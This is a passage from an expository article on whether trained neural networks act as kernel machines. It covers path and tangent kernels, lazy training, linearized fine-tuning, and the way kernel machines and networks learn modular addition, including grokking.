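| Log-probability | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.014 |

The parameter follows the same path in both rows, but as the classifier gets better at the example, the weight falls in the first row and the kernel falls in the second. The reduction has moved the error from the weights into the kernel, so examples that a network keeps getting wrong build up larger kernel values. Bell and colleagues noticed this in their three-cluster network, where some points near class boundaries contributed slightly more than others in their class.

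Squared error does not allow such a rearrangement because its derivative is proportional to the remaining error, which changes throughout training. Bell and colleagues leave open which other losses allow the reduction.

Mini-batches cause a further difficulty because an example has zero weight whenever it is outside the current batch, so its weight is no longer constant. The formula for separate steps still holds, with each sum running over that batch. One could put the zeros into the features of the training copies, but this again relies on treating the two copies differently. A learning rate that changes over time doesn't cause this problem, because it multiplies all the examples equally and can go into the kernel.

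The term $b$ is constant only if the untrained network gives every input the same output. Bell and colleagues ensure this by setting all the weights in the last layer to zero before training. With ten classes, each class then starts with a log-probability of about −2.30. For a network with ordinary random initial weights, treating $b$ as constant makes the formula approximate. This seems the least serious of the restrictions, since one can subtract the untrained network's output and apply the formula to the change produced by training.

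In the dissertation *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, Bell (2024) acknowledges that the exact equivalence requires significant restrictions on the loss and the model, then derives a general version that accepts any starting output and needs no separate copies. That version is still an exact sum over steps and examples, but it is not symmetric, and Bell describes it as "no longer strictly a kernel".

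### A kernel that depends on the labels

Researchers usually choose a kernel before training, but a path kernel can be computed only afterward. The path kernel also depends on the labels, which are the correct outputs in the training data. In the model $w^2x$, training on the pair (1, 2) made the tangent kernel grow eightfold. If the pair had been (1, 0.25), the starting output would already have been correct, so the tangent kernel would not have changed.

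A model with a learned kernel still fits the definition of a kernel machine. Domingos points out that kernels may be learned, and researchers had studied methods for learning them well before 2020. A learned kernel can also be used to fit a new classifier. Guo and colleagues used the gradients of trained networks as features and fitted a new linear classifier to separate points on a closed curve from points inside it. The classifier recovered the boundary closely for a circle and for a narrow ellipse. A Gaussian kernel on the raw inputs was competitive on the circle but did less well on the ellipse.

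The objection is stronger against the explanation that the kernel form is supposed to give. In a machine with a preselected kernel, what the machine learned from the data is in the weights. In the single machine of Bell and colleagues, every training example has the same weight, the learning rate, so everything that training achieved is in the kernel. Bell and colleagues similarly conclude that the kernel carries nearly all the information the network uses. Saying that such a network compares inputs with its training examples therefore leaves out most of what one would want to know, which is how the network came to treat some inputs as similar.

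The learned kernel also does not work like a lookup in the everyday sense. In the three-cluster experiment, kernel values were not proportional to the distance between points, and in most directions predictions became more confident farther from the training data. Bell and colleagues found that most contributions to a prediction reflected an overall change in the network's internal representation. They suggest that a network mainly fits a transformation of its input space, using a broad aggregate of the data, and then does only a trivial calculation on the result.

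The kernel isn't unique either. The path between two successive sets of weights could change one weight at a time instead of following a straight line. This would give different averages, and so a different kernel, but the same outputs. A similarity score from such a kernel therefore depends partly on the choice of path.

### Random batches and practical optimizers

Domingos extended the theorem to random batches by counting an example only at the moments when it was in the batch, and left most other variants of gradient descent as an open problem. Guo and colleagues took this up in March 2026. For stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a random batch at each step, they prove that after $k$ steps

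$$\mathbb{E}[f(x; w_k)] = f(x; w_0) - \mathbb{E}\left[\int_0^{k\epsilon} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell'_i(t)\,K_t(x, x_i)\,dt\right] + O(\epsilon).$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random choices of batches, and the factor $1/m$ appears because the paper's loss is an average over the examples. The last term means that, for a fixed total training time, the error is at most a constant times the learning rate.

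The proof replaces the sequence of steps with a continuous random path. On average the path follows the full gradient, and its fluctuations have the same covariance as the batch gradients. A version of the chain rule for random paths then gives the kernel sum, a noise term that averages to zero, and a remainder proportional to the learning rate.

The same order of error holds for SGD with momentum and for RMSprop, an optimizer that scales each parameter's step by its recent gradients. Adam's error is larger, of order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, because its momentum carries batch noise into later steps. Cutting the learning rate by a factor of 100 therefore reduces Adam's bound only tenfold. The proof for Adam assumes that its two memory settings approach 1 as the learning rate shrinks, but practitioners usually keep them fixed.

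Training with momentum makes the model less like an ordinary kernel machine. The formula pairs the query's gradient at one time with the example's gradient at an earlier time, so swapping the two inputs changes the result.

Because these formulas describe an average, they do not give the output of any particular network. In a second paper from June 2026, Guo and colleagues measured how much individual runs vary. For each of several batch sizes, they trained a small classifier 20 times from the same starting point, changing only the order of the batches. The outputs varied most with batches of 4, especially near the boundary between the classes, and hardly at all when each batch contained all 800 training examples. They also prove a bound on how far the random path's output is likely to differ from its average. The bound is smaller for smaller learning rates and larger batches, but it grows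 exponentially with training time. For a single run, the step-by-step formula of Bell and colleagues is more informative because it is exact for the batches that the run used.

The June paper also works out the terms of order $\epsilon$ that the first formula leaves in its remainder. For full-batch gradient descent, the only such term is the curvature-weighted sum over training examples. Including it reduces the error to order $\epsilon^2$, so halving the learning rate divides the error by about four. Guo and colleagues confirmed this on a small regression problem with learning rates from 0.1 to 0.005. The errors were larger for inputs outside the training range but shrank at the same rate.

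SGD adds a second correction:

$$\frac{\epsilon}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\int_0^T \mathrm{Tr}\big(\nabla^2 f(x; w(t))\,\Sigma(w(t))\big)\,dt\right].$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much the gradient varies from batch to batch, and $\nabla^2 f$ describes how the query's output curves as the parameters change. The term is large when the output curves sharply in the directions in which the batch gradients vary. This part of the prediction falls outside the kernel form because it does not compare the query's gradient with the examples' gradients. It is small at low learning rates, shrinks as the batches grow, and is zero when each batch contains all the data.

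### Errors that training cannot correct

All these formulas imply a limit on what a network can learn. If a query's gradient is at right angles to every training gradient throughout training, each term in the sum is zero and the output for that query stays at its initial value. Bell states this as a theorem and argues that it explains why several methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs work by examining gradients.

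Guo and colleagues use a related idea to account for generalization error. A kernel acts on a function by averaging it over the inputs, weighted by similarity. Its null space is the set of functions that it turns into zero. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the target is $x + x^2$, and the model is $wx$, whose kernel is $xx'$. Training brings $w$ to 1 and leaves an error of $x^2$. Averaging $x' \cdot x'^2$ over the inputs gives zero, so this error is in the null space, and no change in $w$ would reduce it. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that, for squared error, once training has settled, the remaining error is close to the null space of the final tangent kernel, with a probability that approaches 1 as the learning rate shrinks.

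The proof, however, defines the loss as an average over the entire distribution of inputs, not over a finite training set. It therefore covers errors that would remain even with unlimited data. The theorem does not address the harder question about generalization, which is why a network that has fitted a limited number of examples does well on others.

To test unfamiliar inputs, they trained a network on the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and plotted the gradients of all ten digits on a two-dimensional map. The trained digits formed separate clusters, but 5 to 9 did not, not even 7, which looks like 1. They also gave printed digits to a network trained on all ten handwritten digits. It was fairly accurate on 0 to 5 and 8 but poor on 6, 7 and 9, and its accuracy tended to be higher where the gradients of the printed and handwritten digits were more alike. The letters M, N, U, V and A had uniformly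 low similarity to the digits.

Guo and colleagues conclude that the network mainly memorizes and interpolates. The evidence for this is mixed. The first network's training did not reward it for telling 5 from 6, and a digit classifier has no correct answer for the letter M. Only the printed digits tested whether learning carried over to a new kind of input, and for seven of the ten it largely did. The experiments better support using gradient similarity to predict when a network is likely to fail.

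### The objections that remain

The versions of the formula differ in which parts of the ordinary definition they satisfy:

| Version | Weights independent of the query | Symmetric kernel | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path kernel (Domingos) | No | Yes | Infinitesimal steps |
| Loss-weighted path kernel (Domingos) | Yes | No | Infinitesimal steps |
| One machine per step (Bell and colleagues) | Yes | Only with separate training and test copies | Constant starting output |
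| Single machine (Bell and colleagues) | Yes | Only with separate training and test copies | Constant starting output; cross-entropy, with log-probabilities as outputs |
| General version (Bell) | Yes, within each step | No | Differentiable model and loss |

Finite steps and random batches are no longer good reasons to doubt that a network's output is a sum over its training examples. The objection about query-dependent weights still holds for networks trained on squared error, unless we allow a different kernel for every step. None of the fixes removes the kernel's dependence on the labels, and this dependence matters more in the single-machine version, where everything the network learns is in the kernel.

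If the kernel stays the same from step to step while the weights change, one can also merge the machines by adding up the weights instead of the kernels. This works for any loss and resolves the objection about labels, because the kernel is available before training starts. The kernel stays exactly the same for linear models, and approximately the same for neural networks whose gradients hardly change during training.

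## When does a trained network behave like a machine with a fixed kernel?

A network's tangent kernel usually changes during training. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that this change disappears as the network's width goes to infinity. Width is the number of units in the hidden layers, which lie between the input and the output. In this limit, the kernel follows a formula that depends only on the network's depth, the function each unit applies and the spread of the random starting weights. The kernel stays the same throughout training, so one could write it down before seeing any data.

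The main objections to Domingos's formula do not apply to a network in this fixed-kernel regime, also known as lazy training. Such a network is very nearly a kernel machine in the ordinary sense. It is still uncertain how many useful networks train this way.

### Why the kernel of a wide network stays still

Sutherland (2024), in *Neural Tangent Kernels*, explains the result with a network that has one hidden layer of $N$ units:

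$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} \sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j\, \sigma(w_j \cdot x).$$

Each $a_j$ is fixed at +1 or −1, and training adjusts only the weights $w_j$, which start as random numbers. The function $\sigma$ can be ReLU or a smooth function. The random terms partly cancel, so their sum grows only like $\sqrt{N}$, and dividing by $\sqrt{N}$ keeps the output about the same size as $N$ grows.

Suppose a network has $N = 10{,}000$ units, its input is the number 1, and training has to raise its output by 1. The output's sensitivity to each weight is roughly $1/\sqrt{N}$, or 0.01. If every weight moves by 0.01 in the direction that raises the output, each adds 0.0001, and together they add 1. With a million units, each weight would need to move only 0.001.

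The tangent kernel of this network is

$$K(x, x') = (x \cdot x')\, \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \sigma'(w_j \cdot x)\, \sigma'(w_j \cdot x').$$

When the weights hardly move, the slopes $\sigma'$ hardly change, so the kernel stays nearly the same. The kernel is also an average over many random units, so two wide networks with different random weights start with nearly the same kernel. For ReLU, the slope is 1 when a unit is on and 0 when it is off, so the average product of a unit's slopes at two inputs is the share of units that are on for both. As the width grows, this share approaches $(\pi - \theta)/2\pi$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the inputs.

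Jacot and colleagues proved the result for deep, fully connected networks by adding one layer at a time. Their proof requires a smooth $\sigma$ and a limited training time. They also compared networks with 500 and 10,000 units per layer. After 200 steps, the narrower network's kernel had visibly grown, while the wider network's kernel had hardly changed.

### The linearized model and its predictions

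If the gradients keep their starting values, one can replace the network with its linearized copy:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x; w) = f(x; w_0) + \nabla f(x; w_0) \cdot (w - w_0).$$

The copy is linear in the parameters but generally not in the input. Lee, Xiao and colleagues proved in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019) that, for squared error and a small enough learning rate, the gap between the outputs of a network and its copy shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width. The bound holds throughout training.

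The copy's prediction has a closed form. Let $X$ stand for all the training inputs, $y$ for their correct outputs, and $K$ for the table of starting kernel values between every pair of training inputs. With half the squared error as the loss, gradient flow gives

$$f_t(x) = f_0(x) + K_0(x, X)\, K^{-1}\left(I - e^{-Kt}\right)\big(y - f_0(X)\big).$$

If $K$ is invertible, the exponential vanishes as training continues, leaving $f_0(x) + \sum_i a_i K_0(x, x_i)$, with weights $a = K^{-1}(y - f_0(X))$. This function is kernel regression on the starting network's errors, and solving a set of linear equations gives it without gradient descent. Pairing units that cancel each other makes the starting output $f_0(x)$ zero.

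Suppose the ReLU network above has infinite width, a starting output of zero and scalar inputs. The angle between two positive inputs is zero, so their kernel is $xx'/2$. The kernel is zero for inputs of opposite sign. Training on input 1 with target 2 gives that example a weight of 2/0.5 = 4, so the output at 10 is 4 × 5 = 20. The output at −10 stays at 0, because no unit that is on for −10 was on for the training input. With a kernel fixed before training, fitting one positive example can therefore make the output grow without limit as the input increases, while leaving it unchanged for every negative input.

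### What takes a network out of the regime

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, argued that the scale of the output is the decisive factor, and that width matters because it often changes this scale. If a model's output is multiplied by a large number $\alpha$, tiny parameter changes can fit the data. Almost any smooth model then trains lazily if its output starts near zero.

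The one-parameter model $w^2x$ shows the effect. Subtracting its starting output, so that the output begins at zero, and multiplying by $\alpha$ gives $\alpha(w^2 - 0.25)x$, with $w$ starting at 0.5. Fitting the pair (1, 2) requires $w^2 = 0.25 + 2/\alpha$. The tangent kernel is proportional to $w^2$, so training multiplies the kernel by $1 + 8/\alpha$. The kernel grows ninefold when $\alpha = 1$ but by only 8 percent when $\alpha = 100$.

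For squared error, Chizat and colleagues give a general criterion. Training is lazy when

$$\|f(w_0) - y\| \, \frac{\|\nabla^2 f(w_0)\|}{\|\nabla f(w_0)\|^2} \ll 1.$$

The first factor is how far the outputs have to move. The fraction measures how sharply the outputs curve as the parameters change, relative to how sensitive they are to those changes. In the example, the whole expression equals $4/\alpha$.

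In a network with one hidden layer, dividing the output by $\sqrt{N}$ makes this quantity shrink as the network gets wider. Dividing by $N$ instead gives a limit in which units still move substantially, no matter how wide the network is. Chizat and colleagues trained both versions to imitate a network with three hidden units. The $\sqrt{N}$ version generalized poorly as its width increased, while the $N$ version's test error stayed fairly close to zero.

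Lee and colleagues' guarantee also applies only when the learning rate is below a threshold set by the kernel. They found that the gap between the network and its copy grows with the amount of training data, although making the network wider can compensate.

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, considered every parameterization that scales a network's layers, starting weights and learning rate by powers of the width. Under the usual default, the learning rate must shrink in inverse proportion to the width to keep the outputs from blowing up, and this puts the network in the fixed-kernel regime. Their alternative, the maximal update parameterization, rescales the first and last layers so that every layer can change as much as possible without a blowup, and the hidden units keep learning at any width.

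### Comparing networks with their linearized copies

One way to measure departure from the regime is to compare the kernel at two moments. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, used the kernel distance

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(K K'^{\top})}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(K K^{\top})}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(K' K'^{\top})}},$$

where $K$ and $K'$ are the tables of kernel values at those moments. The distance is zero if one table is a multiple of the other, as in the model $w^2x$. A more practical measure is the difference in accuracy between a network and its linearized copy.

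The best-known comparisons date from 2018 to 2020 and used image classifiers that are small by current standards. Lee and colleagues trained networks of various widths on 128 handwritten digits and found that the relative change in the kernel was roughly inversely proportional to width, a faster decline than their theorem guarantees. They also trained a residual network with 1,024 channels per layer on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Its outputs and accuracy stayed close to those of its fixed-kernel copy.

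Chizat and colleagues found large gaps on the same photographs. They widened two common architectures and trained each in the ordinary way and in the lazy regime:

| Network on CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, ordinary | Test accuracy, linearized | Training accuracy, linearized |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 89.7% | 61.7% | 61.0% |
| ResNet | 91.0% | 56.7% | 55.0% |

These gaps seem to exaggerate the weakness of fixed kernels, because the linearized copies had not fitted their training data, as the last column shows. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to a badly conditioned set of equations. They cite a specially designed linearized network that reached 77.4 percent and other methods with features fixed in advance that reached 82.3 and 84.2 percent, all still below ordinary training.

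The two groups' results are compatible. Lee and colleagues chose widths and learning rates at which they expected the approximation to hold, and showed that it did. Chizat and colleagues accept that very wide networks can be lazy, but argue that the networks that perform well are far from the lazy limit.

Fort and colleagues asked when in training the useful change happens. They trained a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for varying numbers of epochs, or passes through the data, then froze its tangent kernel and continued training with a linearized copy of the network. Freezing after three or four epochs cut the error to a third or less of the starting kernel's error. Freezing after 30 to 90 epochs matched the result of 200 epochs of ordinary training. Lowering the learning rate did not remove the early advantage of ordinary training, so large steps alone can't explain it. In these networks,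 a fixed kernel describes the later part of training fairly well, but the network must first learn that kernel from the data.

Theory also gives a reason to expect such gaps. Sutherland describes a proof by Yehudai and Shamir that kernel methods need, roughly, a number of examples exponential in the input dimension to learn a single ReLU unit. Gradient descent on the unit itself needs only polynomially many.

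### Can an infinitely wide network learn features?

Jacot and colleagues found that in the infinite-width limit, the activation of each hidden unit does not change during training. They noted that this is puzzling, because researchers usually assume that hidden units learn good representations of the data. Their explanation is that the units change collectively, which lets the lower layers still influence the output.

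Yang and Hu consider the lack of change a fatal weakness of the theory as a model of practical networks. They argue from transfer learning, where a network trained on one task is the starting point for another. A common method keeps the hidden layers and trains a new final layer, and its outcome depends only on how similar the hidden activations are for different inputs. In the fixed-kernel limit these similarities are the same as in the random starting network, so the earlier training does not help. Yang and Hu proved that it does not help even when the whole network is fine-tuned. They also computed the limits for Word2Vec, a method that learns a vector for each word. The fixed-kernel vectors for American cities and states were essentially random, while the maximal update version separated cities from states.

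The forum post *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can’t Learn Features* presented this argument to a wider audience. The commenter johnswentworth objected that a feature might be a combination of many activations, which can change substantially even if each unit barely moves. Suppose each of 10,000 units moves by 0.01. If one adds up their activations with signs that match these movements and divides by 100, the result changes by 1. With unrelated signs, it typically changes by only about 0.01. The commenter also pointed out that when many solutions fit the data, the starting point can influence which one training finds.

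The post's author partly conceded both points but replied that this gives only the weakest kind of transfer. If both tasks involve eyes, for instance, the old training helps only if eyes relate to the output in the same way in both, and it would do harm if the sign of one task's answers were reversed. The author then cited a comparison of finite networks with their kernel solutions, in which the kernel lost 0.5 percent accuracy on handwritten digits, 13 percent on CIFAR and 18 percent on part of ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. The commenter found this moderately persuasive.

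A theorem of Yang and Hu settles most of the disagreement. Within their family of parameterizations, hidden activations change in the infinite-width limit if and only if the similarities between them change, and both change exactly when the network is outside the fixed-kernel regime. Inside the regime, a few combinations of activations may move, but the similarities stay fixed. Infinite width alone does not cause this limitation, which comes from one way of taking the limit.

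The proof covers fully connected networks with particular smooth activation functions, trained for a number of steps that does not grow with the width. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the classification to adaptive optimizers and other architectures. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (2023) identifies the maximal update parameterization as the only stable one in the family that meets the paper's condition for feature learning. This result includes transformers and Adam.

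### Fine-tuning a pretrained model

Fine-tuning adapts a model already trained on a large dataset to a smaller task. The parameters often move little, so the linearized model may be accurate even though it would have described the original training poorly. *Toward a Holistic Approach to Continual Model Merging* (2025) bases this contrast on earlier experiments, and *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) also cites empirical support for the linear approximation in pretrained language models.

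The approximation does not always hold. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) discusses earlier work by Malladi and colleagues, who proved that fine-tuning a language model can follow a fixed kernel under certain conditions. One condition is a meaningful prompt that presents the task in a form familiar from pretraining. But linearization failed in some of Malladi and colleagues' experiments.

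Rahimi Afzal and colleagues tried to keep fine-tuning in the linear range by adding a penalty on the squared distance between the current and pretrained parameters. They used RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters, and LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. The two tasks were judging whether sentences are acceptable English (CoLA) and classifying sentiment (SST-2).

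| Task | Penalty strength | Distance moved by parameters | Output gap from linearized copy | Accuracy of fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 0 | 0.960 | 1.47 | 79.67% |
| CoLA | 10 | 0.350 | 1.12 | 79.57% |
| CoLA | 50 | 0.280 | 1.06 | 74.59% |
| SST-2 | 0 | 2.519 | 2.791 | 91.6% |
| SST-2 | 0.1 | 1.589 | 3.397 | 92.4% |
| SST-2 | 10 | 0.336 | 2.303 | 91.2% |
| SST-2 | 50 | 0.292 | 1.712 | 89.3% |

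A moderate penalty brought the model closer to its copy with little loss of accuracy. This shows that a penalty can make fine-tuning more nearly linear, a weaker claim than the paper's title suggests. On SST-2, the weakest penalty reduced how far the parameters moved but widened the output gap, so small parameter movement is not a reliable sign of linearity. Even the strongest penalty left more than half of the original gap on both tasks.

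Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also tested whether the kernel before fine-tuning predicts accuracy afterward. They computed the kernel from 32 training examples and measured its condition number, roughly the ratio of its largest to smallest eigenvalue. Across four tasks, a lower condition number tended to go with higher accuracy, but the tasks also differ in difficulty, and the relationship could vanish within a single task. On IMDb movie reviews, the condition number ranged from about 10 to 5,899 depending on which parameters they trained, while accuracy stayed between 89.49 and 89.56 percent. They consider comparisons fair only when the kind and number of trained parameters are the same, which excludes some of these comparisons.

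Where the linear approximation holds, the fine-tuned model's answer is the pretrained model's answer plus a weighted sum of similarities to the fine-tuning examples. This is the most literal sense in which the tangent kernel supports the lookup reading of a language model, but it covers only the fine-tuning examples. The similarities come from the pretrained model's gradients, and pretraining could not have made them useful if it had taken place in the fixed-kernel limit.

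## Can a kernel machine learn a general rule?

The lookup reading includes the claim that a trained model computes no reusable procedure. The linear kernel machine that doubles any number is an easy counterexample, because the linear kernel happens to suit doubling. A harder test uses a rule for which the obvious similarity between inputs is useless, usually modular addition.

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. One adds two numbers between 0 and $p-1$ and subtracts the modulus $p$ if the sum is $p$ or more. With modulus 61, 40 + 30 gives 9. The complete addition table for this modulus has 61² = 3,721 entries. Researchers train a model on some of them and test it on the rest.

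### Why ordinary similarity fails

Models usually receive each number as a list of $p$ entries, with a 1 in that number's position and 0 everywhere else. An input is two such lists side by side. Under this encoding, 7 is no closer to 8 than to 50, and two pairs resemble each other only if they share a number in the same place.

Suppose (40, 30) is not among the training pairs. The nearest training pairs share one number with it, such as (40, 12) or (5, 30). Their answers are all wrong for (40, 30), because changing just one of the two numbers always changes the sum. Unless the training set is tiny, the nearest-neighbor method therefore gets every unseen pair wrong, whereas random guessing would be right about once in 61 tries.

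A kernel machine can also draw on more distant examples, so it needs a separate argument. Take a kernel that treats all numbers alike, in the sense that renaming the numbers changes none of the similarities. Such a kernel can register only whether two pairs have the same first number and whether they have the same second number. The machine computes a score for each possible answer $c$, and for an unseen pair the sum over training examples reduces to

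$$f_c(a, b) = u_c(a) + v_c(b).$$

The ideal score is 1 if $a + b = c$ and 0 otherwise. For any $a$ and $c$, exactly one $b$ makes the ideal score 1, so neither $a$ nor $b$ alone gives any information about whether $c$ is right. Over the whole table, the function of this form with the smallest squared error is the constant $1/p$. The machine can fit its training pairs perfectly, but its total error falls only as the training set covers more of the table.

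Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, proved a general theorem of this kind for every kernel machine whose kernel treats all numbers alike and does not depend on the training data. (Without the second condition, any learning algorithm would count as a kernel method.) They considered two versions of the task. In classification, the input is a pair and the model picks the answer from $p$ options. In regression, the input is a triple $(a, b, c)$, and the model must output $p$ if $a + b = c$ and 0 otherwise.

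In both versions, the training set must contain at least a fixed fraction of all possible cases, however large $p$ is. With less data, the expected squared error is at least half that of a model that always outputs zero. The proof uses symmetry. If a method ignores the names of the numbers, true addition is exactly as hard for it to learn as addition with the names shuffled. A kernel machine with $n$ training examples can only combine $n$ functions, and when $n$ is too small, its combinations cannot come close to all the shuffled versions.

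Networks can do better. Mohamadi and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer whose units square their input. They proved that such a network generalizes from far fewer examples if it fits its training data and is suitably regularized, which here means that its largest weight is about as small as possible:

| Version | Possible cases | Share needed with a fixed kernel | Share sufficient for a regularized network |
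|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | $p^3$ | A constant fraction | About $1/p$ |
| Classification | $p^2$ | A constant fraction | About $1/p^{1/3}$ |

The last column leaves out constants and logarithms, so it shows a trend, not actual percentages. If the modulus becomes eight times as large, the share falls to an eighth of its previous value in regression and to half in classification.

The comparison is most direct for regression, where both bounds concern squared error. In classification, the lower bound for kernels concerns squared error, while the upper bound for networks concerns the rate of wrong answers. A model can have a large squared error and still answer correctly, as long as the right answer gets the highest score. Mohamadi and colleagues left open whether fixed kernels must also fail when judged by their rate of wrong answers. They also did not prove that gradient descent finds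 the networks in the last column, though in their experiments a very small penalty on the largest weight was enough for it to do so.

### Delayed generalization

Networks trained on modular addition often fit all their training pairs while their accuracy on the other pairs stays near zero. Much later, that accuracy becomes nearly perfect. Researchers call this delayed generalization, or grokking. Mohamadi and colleagues explain that it happens because the network leaves the fixed-kernel regime late in training. Random starting weights make no number special, so the limit on fixed kernels applies as long as the network's tangent kernel hardly changes. They proved that such a kernel can still fit any consistent set of training labels if the network is moderately wide, which would explain the early memorization.

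They then measured the tangent kernel during training. In two-layer networks and in a one-layer transformer, it hardly changed until the network had fitted its training data, then changed drastically. Starting from smaller weights shortened the delay and could remove it, though training took longer overall. Small weights had to grow a great deal before the network could fit the data, and this growth took the network out of the fixed-kernel regime.

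Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026) dispute this timing in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*. They found that the features of one-layer transformers changed continuously throughout training. They also argue that multiplying the network's output by a constant, a common way to make training lazier, has effects that are hard to separate from those of the learning rate and of weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. The results may disagree partly because the two groups measured different things. Mohamadi and colleagues recorded the absolute change in the kernel, which also grows if every similarity is multiplied by the same factor. Some of the late jump could therefore come from larger weights, without any change in which inputs the network treats as similar.

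In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) tested a network's hidden features separately from its answers. They trained networks with one hidden layer on addition with modulus 31, using an optimizer that takes steps of fixed length regardless of the gradient's size. Over a period chosen in advance, the training loss varied by less than 8 percent and the networks answered every training pair correctly, while accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90 percent. At intervals, they also fitted a separate output layer to the current hidden features, using only the training pairs. In all 20 runs, this layer reached 90 percent accuracy on unseen pairs more than 3,000 steps before the network itself did, so the features could already support the rule while the network was still giving wrong answers.

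### A kernel machine that learns its similarity measure

If the decisive change is in what the model treats as similar, a kernel machine should be able to learn modular addition too, provided that something adjusts its kernel. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, tested this with an algorithm called the Recursive Feature Machine. It uses no neural network and no gradient descent. One of the kernels they used was

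$$k_M(x, x') = (x^\top M x')^2,$$

where the matrix $M$ determines how much each direction in the input counts. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Fit a kernel machine to the training data with the current $M$. In the first round, $M$ is the identity matrix, which gives every direction equal weight.
2. At each training example, compute how sensitive the machine's outputs are to each entry of the input. Multiply these sensitivities together in pairs and average the products over the examples, which gives a matrix that is large in the directions that affect the output most.
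3. Take the square root of this matrix as the new $M$ and return to the first step.

The sensitivities here are to the inputs, whereas the tangent kernel uses sensitivities to the parameters.

Mallinar and colleagues ran the algorithm for 30 rounds on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 61. In every round, they solved the equations for the example weights exactly, so the training loss was zero. For about the first eight rounds, accuracy on unseen pairs was near zero and the test loss did not improve. Accuracy then rose to 100 percent within a few more rounds, which the constant training loss could not have predicted.

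The matrix $M$ had been changing all along. For addition, the entries in the part of $M$ that links first numbers with second numbers became nearly constant along each diagonal, so the entry for a first number $a$ and a second number $b$ depended almost entirely on $a - b$ modulo 61. A measure of this pattern improved almost steadily during the rounds in which accuracy was flat.

A short calculation shows why stripes help. Write $m(d)$ for the value on the diagonal with difference $d$. For two pairs $(a, b)$ and $(a', b')$, the expression inside the square of the kernel includes

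$$m(a - b') + m(a' - b).$$

The differences $a - b'$ and $a' - b$ are equal modulo 61 exactly when $a + b$ and $a' + b'$ are. For example, (3, 5) and (60, 9) both sum to 8 modulo 61. They have no number in common, so the original kernel gives them a similarity of zero. But 3 − 9 and 60 − 5 are both 55 modulo 61, so the two terms are the same. Squaring the expression produces the product $2\,m(a - b')\,m(a' - b)$, which is twice a square, and so cannot be negative, when the sums match. Otherwise it multiplies the values of two different diagonals. Averaged over the table, the product is largest for pairs with the same sum.

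The exact values on the diagonals matter little. Mallinar and colleagues filled a striped matrix with random numbers, used it to transform the inputs and trained an ordinary Gaussian kernel machine on the result. This machine generalized better than the one that had to learn its own matrix. The same transformation also sped up learning in neural networks. With 17.5 percent of the table used for training, networks given the transformed inputs reached 100 percent accuracy within several hundred passes through the data, while networks given the ordinary inputs had not reached it after 3,000.

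Unlike a neural network, the trained kernel machine keeps all its training pairs and compares each new pair with every one of them. It gets every unseen pair right, even though no stored pair that shares a number with the new one has the same answer. A machine that stores examples and compares inputs with them can therefore follow a general rule, which in this case is built into the comparison.

However, the machine generalizes only by filling in the missing entries of a finite table. Its input cannot represent the number 61 or anything larger, and training it with one modulus does not teach it to work with another.

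### The Fourier method

Mallinar and colleagues argue that the machine carries out a method that other researchers had already found in neural networks trained on this task. The method turns numbers into angles. At frequency $k$, the number $a$ becomes a rotation by $2\pi k a/p$. Rotating by the angle for $a$ and then by the angle for $b$ gives the angle for $a + b$, and because full turns cancel out, the modulus takes care of itself. The method then compares this angle with the angle for each possible answer $c$ and averages over all the frequencies:

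$$\text{score}(c) = \frac{1}{p} \sum_{k=0}^{p-1} \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a + b - c)}{p}\right).$$

The score is 1 for the right answer and 0 for all others. For example, in 1 + 2 with modulus 3, the rotations at frequency 1 are 120 and 240 degrees. They add up to a full turn, the same angle as for 0, so the cosines for the answers 0, 1 and 2 are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Frequency 2 gives the same three values, and frequency 0 gives 1 for every answer. Averaging over the three frequencies gives scores of 1, 0 and 0, so the method correctly picks 0.

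Striped matrices are closely related to this method because a Fourier transform makes them diagonal. Mallinar and colleagues proved that kernel machines with suitable striped matrices carry out exactly the Fourier method for modular subtraction. But their proof assumes that training covers the entire table and that each possible answer has its own specially constructed matrix. In the experiments, the machine learned a single matrix from part of the table, so it remains a conjecture that the trained machine uses the Fourier method.

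*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reverse-engineers two-layer neural networks and describes delayed generalization as a three-stage process in which weight decay removes frequencies that are not part of the learned features. Mallinar and colleagues found the same stripes in the first layer of their neural networks as in the kernel machine.

### Supplying the features in advance

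The limit that Mohamadi and colleagues proved does not apply to a kernel that distinguishes between the numbers. In *Structured Features Overfit Where Random Features Grok*, Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026) gave a linear model a fixed set of waves across the table for modulus 97. Because its features are fixed, the model is a kernel machine with a fixed kernel. They trained it on 3,763 of the 9,409 pairs to learn subtraction, which corresponds to just one of the waves.

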